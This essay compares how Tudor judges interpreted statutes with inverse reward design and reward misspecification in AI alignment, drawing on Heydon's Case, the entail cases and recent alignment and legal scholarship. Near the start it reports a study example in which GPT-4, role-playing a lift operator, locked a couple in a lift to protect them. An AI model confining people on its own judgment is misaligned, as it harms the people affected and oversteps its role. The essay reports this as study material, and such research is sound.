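Scholars have begun to compare legal interpretation with the design of AI systems, though mostly to answer other questions. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studies Constitutional AI, which trains a language model with a list of written principles. The researchers worry that models read the same principle in different ways. In one of their examples, GPT-4, an older model, played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. It locked a couple in the lift to protect them from an epidemic, and later let them out because keeping them there might do more harm.

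The researchers tested two remedies on 5,000 scenarios. One was to rewrite ambiguous rules, as a legislature or agency might, and the other was to tell the models how to interpret them, as legal canons tell judges. Both made a panel of models agree more often about whether a response complied with a rule. But models can agree without finding out what the author wanted. A panel that always took "the warden of the Fleet" to mean every gaoler would be perfectly consistent, whether or not the author meant that.

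He and colleagues observe that legislatures leave records that help courts understand why they passed a law, whereas Constitutional AI has no comparable record for its principles. A model that has to apply those principles is like a judge who has the statute but no evidence of the mischief it was meant to remedy.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models with judges. Both apply patterns from the past to new situations, with training data playing the role of precedent for the model. When precedents support several answers equally well, a judge chooses between them by considering justice, policy or principle. Caputo looks for guidance on such choices in the work of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who emphasised principles, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who emphasised analogies between cases. Inverse reward design has no equivalent step, so when the evidence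 doesn't settle the question, the robot can only rely on its prior and act cautiously.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) is about getting AI systems to follow the law. Its open questions include how AI systems might obey both the letter and the spirit of the law, and whether laws made for people can usefully govern them.

The closest published comparison is with contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the inverse reward design paper, and Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, argue that contracts and reward functions have gaps for many of the same reasons. Nobody can think of everything, careful drafting is expensive, and some conditions are hard to describe or check. For example, a promise to pay $200 for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Some gaps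 are deliberate, because the parties expect a court to know more when a dispute arises. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should treat a faulty reward function as normal rather than as a sign of bad engineering.

Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, a vase stands in its path. The reward function does not mention vases, so the robot knocks it over, whereas a person hired on the same terms would walk around it. Inverse reward design could handle the vase in the same way as the lava, since there were no vases in training and the designer's silence about them is therefore not evidence that they don't matter.

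Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain the worker's behaviour differently. She knows that law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract, and that she may lose money, her reputation or a clear conscience if she breaks a vase. They conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI systems will need to draw on outside norms like these. They consider learning a community's norms a separate research programme from learning an individual's preferences.

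They do not think engineers could program the norms in, because the norms vary too much with circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, perhaps the worker should let the vase break. But if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods, perhaps she should go around it after all.

Edelman draws a similar distinction between two senses of "the equity of the statute". The older sense is a principle of justice from outside the statute, while the modern sense means little more than reading the words in light of their context and purpose. Inverse reward design resembles only the modern sense. The worker's unwritten terms are closer to the older one, as is the maxim Earl used in *Riggs v. Palmer*, that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Earl could apply that maxim without estimating how likely it was that New York's lawmakers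 had wanted murderers to inherit.

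## Where judging departs from inferring

Tudor judges, like Judge Earl in *Riggs v. Palmer*, sometimes decided cases for reasons that did not depend on what the lawmakers had wanted, although they usually presented the result as the lawmakers' intent. Their work resembles inverse reward design only to the extent that they were estimating that intent rather than adding something of their own.

### Deciding under doubt

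A robot that is unsure what its designer wanted can often avoid the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used cautious planning to keep the robot out of lava. They also tried measuring rewards against its starting position, which makes it tend to stay where it is when its reward estimates vary widely. A court can't avoid the problem by doing nothing, because if two people claim the same land and the judges don't act, the one in possession keeps it.

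Even so, judges sometimes put off a decision. In Capel's Case, a land dispute that began in 1581, they tried in 1583 to persuade the parties to settle, according to Baker, but they still had to decide it in 1592. In 1601 the Court of Common Pleas managed to avoid a constitutional question. The Privy Council had imprisoned a merchant, John Bate, for pulling out of an East India Company venture. Justice Walmsley wanted to free him under Magna Carta. The other judges agreed that the Council had acted unlawfully, but they refused Bate bail because they found that he had become a litigant in their court only to qualify for its protection. Bate therefore lost even though the court left the constitutional question open.

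A judge also could not wait for Parliament to clear up the doubt. Linguistic DNA reproduces an early law text that points out that new cases arise every day and that the injured party suffers in the meantime.

Judges therefore needed a rule for doubtful cases, and lawyers offered them several. In Heydon's Case the rule was to "advance the remedy". *A Treatise Concerning Statutes, or Acts of Parliament* holds that a judge in doubt should presume that a law means what its words show. (The treatise dates from about 1590 and bears the name of Sir Christopher Hatton, the lord chancellor, but Baker thinks he may not have written it.) Another text that Linguistic DNA reproduces says that judges should read a doubtful law in the way that best agrees with equity. These rules can lead to different results in the same case, so they cannot all be reliable guides to what the lawmakers wanted.

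A judge can lean towards the remedy without changing his mind about the makers. Let $p$ be the probability that they wanted the remedy to cover the case. He should apply it if

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{apply}}}{c_{\text{apply}} + c_{\text{withhold}}}$$

where $c_{\text{apply}}$ is the harm of applying the remedy wrongly and $c_{\text{withhold}}$ is the harm of withholding it wrongly. If the two harms are equal, he needs to be more than 50% sure. If withholding is five times as bad, he needs only about 17%. In the earlier calculation for the Act of 1378, the less favourable assumption about drafting left an 18% chance that Parliament meant all gaolers. A judge who thought it five times worse to fail a creditor than to charge a gaoler wrongly would extend the Act on those figures, even though he believed that Parliament had probably meant only the Fleet.

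The lean could be a belief about the lawmakers. A Parliament that expected people to look for loopholes might have preferred a remedy that sometimes went too far to one that was easy to escape. This is plausible for the Act of 1539, since its drafters were dealing with religious houses that were already giving away long leases. It is less plausible for the Act on absent parsons, in which Parliament carefully exempted several groups. If the lean were only a belief, judges would have adjusted it to each statute. Coke's printed report recommends it for all statutes, so it looks more like a policy.

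Hatton thought judges should never extend the harshest penal statutes beyond any meaning their words could bear, though he accepted that a statute about killing a master covered a servant who killed his mistress. He also rejected Cicero's saying that it is better to condemn an innocent man than to let a guilty one escape trial. This was his own view of which mistake was worse, and he did not attribute it to any Parliament.

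Inverse reward design also adds a policy to its inference, so the judges' lean towards the remedy weakens the comparison less than it may seem to. Alice's proxy contains no instruction to be cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose worst-case planning themselves, and they say so. A judge could likewise estimate the makers' intent and then lean towards the remedy, but the Tudor judges seldom separated the two steps. It is therefore often unclear from their decisions whether they were confident about what the makers intended or merely thought it worse to refuse the remedy wrongly than to grant it wrongly.

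### The presumption of public good

Coke's report of Heydon's Case presents the makers of statutes as acting for the public good. In another case of 1584, cited by Baker, Coke reports that judges had always interpreted general statutes by the rule of the common law, which he described as built on "the perfection of reason". The judges thus began with a strong prior that Parliament had wanted something beneficial and consistent with the rest of the law.

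Presuming that Parliament aimed at the public good can be sensible, because there were common lawyers in Parliament and a bill's supporters usually had to defend it as a public benefit. But the presumption is evidence about the lawmakers only if other evidence can defeat it. Under Bayes' rule, an aim with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the judge learns, so a judge who will not consider that a Parliament might have acted selfishly cannot discover that one did.

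A judge's stated reason can show whether he is still considering what the lawmakers intended. Chapter 11 of the 1225 version of Magna Carta barred the Court of King's Bench from hearing ordinary private lawsuits, but by Elizabeth I's reign the court was hearing them. In 1599 the chief justices Popham and Anderson explained that the law made an exception to the chapter so that no subject should be without a remedy. Baker suggests they might have done better to say that the original mischief had gone, because the King's Bench now sat permanently in Westminster Hall. Either reason would have let the court keep hearing these suits, but only Baker's depends on why the chapter was made.

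### De Donis and the barring of entails

The Elizabethan decisions on entails show the presumption at its strongest. De Donis, the 1285 chapter that protected entails, denied recipients of entailed land any power to sell it. Baker thinks its makers probably meant to protect only the recipients' children, or at most the first three generations. Later lawyers reasoned that nobody could inherit more than his ancestor had, so the restriction passed to every heir in turn, potentially for centuries.

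Lawyers had devised the common recovery in the fifteenth century to break entails. In Capel's Case the judges held that a recovery also defeated the rights of the people the donor had named to take the land if the recipient's descendants died out. Baker calls this decision "contrary to legal logic".

Landowners who wanted to keep their estates in the family responded with perpetuity clauses. Under a typical clause, an heir who merely began a recovery lost the land to the next person in line, as if the heir had died. These clauses would not have worked at common law, but the Statutes of Uses and Wills seemed to permit them. The Statute of Wills, for example, let an owner dispose of his land "at his free will and pleasure".

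In Chudleigh's Case (1594) and Germyn v. Arscott (1595), the judges attacked the clauses, complaining that a father bound by one could not provide for his daughters and younger sons, while his eldest son could behave as badly as he liked and still inherit. Anderson predicted that nobody would dare to rent land and that it would soon lie untilled. Warburton, speaking in another case in 1601, called this argument frivolous. But the judges' general view prevailed, and by 1613 they had settled that a landowner could not prevent his heirs from barring an entail.

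This is reasonable inference as a reading of the Statutes of Uses and Wills. Landowners had been using trusts to avoid feudal dues, and Henry VIII wanted the revenue. His Parliaments were probably not thinking about perpetuity clauses, so the statutes' broad wording is weak evidence that Parliament wanted to allow such clauses. The judges could fairly call the clauses a side effect.

The same argument does not work for De Donis, because Parliament had deliberately taken away the power to sell. If Parliament had only the first few generations in mind, a judge could infer that it would not have objected to a distant descendant selling in the 1590s. But Coke called barring the entail the birthright of every tenant in tail, which would include the first recipient, whom Parliament had meant to restrain. By contrast, a robot using inverse reward design may distrust Alice's formula on lava, but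 it still follows it on grass.

The judges also had some reason to doubt that the makers of De Donis had acted for the public good. Hatton reports, citing St German's dialogue, that critics attributed the statute to the "self-love" of the lords and gentlemen in Parliament, who wanted to preserve their families' names and honours. Lords with that motive might have accepted some harm to buyers and tenants if it let them keep their own land. So although the harm was a good reason to change the law in the 1590s, it was poor evidence of what Parliament had wanted in 1285.

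The judges also could not claim that the Parliament of their own day had asked for the change. Parliament discussed a bill for "cutting off perpetuities" in 1593, while Chudleigh's Case was pending, but did not pass it. Bills fail for many reasons, so the failure does not prove that Parliament supported the clauses. Even so, Baker concludes that the judges' treatment of De Donis "verged on repeal" and gave effect to new ideas about owning land.

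This difference damages the comparison most. In the entail cases, the judges used the presumption of public good against what Parliament had plainly decided about a situation it had in view, so they were no longer estimating what the lawmakers wanted. Inverse reward design also needs a prior and will also go wrong if the prior is bad, but a bad prior is a mistake within an inference.

### Drafters who knew how judges read

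In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, Alice expects the robot to pursue her proxy more or less literally. She does not know that it will treat the proxy as evidence and look for gaps. Parliament's drafters knew that judges did this, and they wrote their long preambles partly to stop them.

A designer who knew how the robot interprets scores would also write them differently. Suppose Alice builds a heatproof robot and does not mind if it crosses lava. If she gives lava a score of zero, the robot will treat the zero as a possible oversight, because a deliberate zero and an accidental one lead to the same behaviour on the lawns and paths of the training environment. The basic method gives her no way to tell the robot that the zero is deliberate, so she would have to add some lava to the training environment.

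Parliament could pass an Act to explain an earlier one, though it rarely did. Judges read the Statute of Wills literally because they took the explanatory Act of 1543 as a hint to do so. Baker mentions two similar Acts, one of 1589 on the forcible seizure of land and one of 1593 on the Act of 1539 that the barons had interpreted in Heydon's Case. But judges thought they should construe explanatory Acts generously, so Parliament's explanations were also open to interpretation.

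The judge's inference is harder because he has to allow for how the drafters expected judges to treat their words, as with the Act of 1378. A preamble is also less reliable evidence of the mischief if the drafter wrote it to influence judges, since he had a reason to leave out anything that might encourage them to extend the statute.

This problem limits the basic model more than the comparison as a whole. Researchers could change the model so that Alice expects a robot that interprets her instead of one that takes her literally, and then work out which proxy she would write for it. The calculation would be more complicated, because the robot would have to consider what Alice thinks it will do, but it would still be an inference about what she wants.

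### Notice and evasion

Parliament writes statutes for everyone who has to obey them. A judge might be 90% sure that the lawmakers meant to punish what a man did and still think it unfair to punish him, because nobody reading the Act could have known it was punishable. If he thinks it unfair, he should decide against the lawmakers' probable intent. The robot never has to make this choice, because Alice writes her reward function only for the robot and nobody else has relied on it.

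Tudor lawyers recognised the value of notice. According to the text in Linguistic DNA that favours equity in doubtful cases, a law has to be published in words people can understand, because otherwise they cannot obey it. The law often fell short of this. Hatton explains that an Act without a starting date took effect from the first day of the parliamentary session, so people could break it before they had heard of it. He would have said that only a properly published law should bind, but he deferred to judges who evidently thought otherwise. Baker relates that in 1593 Francis Bacon complained that there were too many statutes for ordinary people to follow or for lawyers to understand.

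Bray's argument that the mischief rule makes results easier to predict is most persuasive when the law is new. By Elizabeth's reign, few gaolers can have known what the Fleet had been like in 1378, but their lawyers could have told them that the courts applied the Act to every prison. A judge concerned about notice therefore had a reason to keep the extension even if it had been a mistake.

Notice did not clearly favour either side in the entail cases. Families had paid for perpetuity clauses in reliance on the statutes' words, and the judges upset their plans. But an owner of entailed land could not grant a lease longer than twenty-one years, and his heir could evict a tenant whose lease broke the rules, though the tenant might not have known that the land was entailed.

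Sometimes fairness to other people and the aim of the statute lead to the same reading. A law of Edward III made goods "bought" by forestallers, dealers who bought up goods before they reached the market, forfeit to the king. Hatton points out that if goods counted as bought as soon as the parties agreed, the king could take them before the forestaller had paid, and the loss would fall on an innocent seller instead of the forestaller. Judges therefore required payment as well as agreement.

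Inverse reward design also has no separate group of people trying to evade the rule. The robot both reads Alice's formula and acts on it, so if it stops looking for loopholes, the problem is largely solved. A judge reads a statute after somebody else has acted, and the next landowner's lawyer will read the decision and draft documents to get around it. The judge may therefore want a broad rule that is hard to escape, even if a narrower one is a slightly better guess at what the lawmakers intended.

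A judge can include some of this concern for notice in the inference by assuming that the makers wanted people to be able to understand and obey the Act. But he would presumably still want to treat people fairly even if he learned that the makers had not cared about notice. To that extent, notice is a separate value that the model leaves out.

### The judges' reading as law

A Tudor judge's reading of a statute was legally binding whether or not it matched what its makers had wanted. Hatton said that even if all the members of a Parliament met again voluntarily after it had ended, they would have no right to interpret their own Act. That power belonged to the judges, whose authority nobody tried to control. Alice, by contrast, can tell the robot that it has misunderstood her and change its reward function.

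Some judges claimed more than a right to interpret statutes. *The Equity of a Statute* quotes an early seventeenth-century case, *Sheffield v. Ratcliffe*, on the judges' authority over statutes "to mould them to the truest and best use". On this view, a judge does not need to know what the lawmakers wanted, and he is not mistaken if they would have disagreed.

Most Tudor judges still said that they were following the makers' intent, and their having the last word does not show that they were insincere. A referee's decision is also final, but he is still trying to see whether the ball crossed the line. The judges' mistakes, however, were hard to discover. If a robot misjudges what Alice wants and drives into lava, she soon sees the mistake. If the judges were wrong to think that Parliament had meant every gaoler in 1378, they still produced a workable rule about gaolers, and later lawyers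 learned it as the meaning of the Act. Coke said in 1602 that one reason for publishing law reports was that they contained the "true and genuine sense" of statutes, so an early misreading could become the authority for later misreadings.

Parliament could correct the judges' reading of a statute by passing another Act. But Elizabeth's parliaments met infrequently, and their members might leave a reading alone because they found it useful or had more urgent business. Parliament's failure to correct a reading is therefore weak evidence that the judges had understood what the statute's makers intended.

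Because judicial readings are final, it is hard to know how well the old method worked, even where the judges were sincerely trying to infer intent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the true reward in their experiments, so they could count how often the robot entered lava. Most of the Tudor cases have no independent record of what the lawmakers would have said, so nobody can calculate how often the judges were right.
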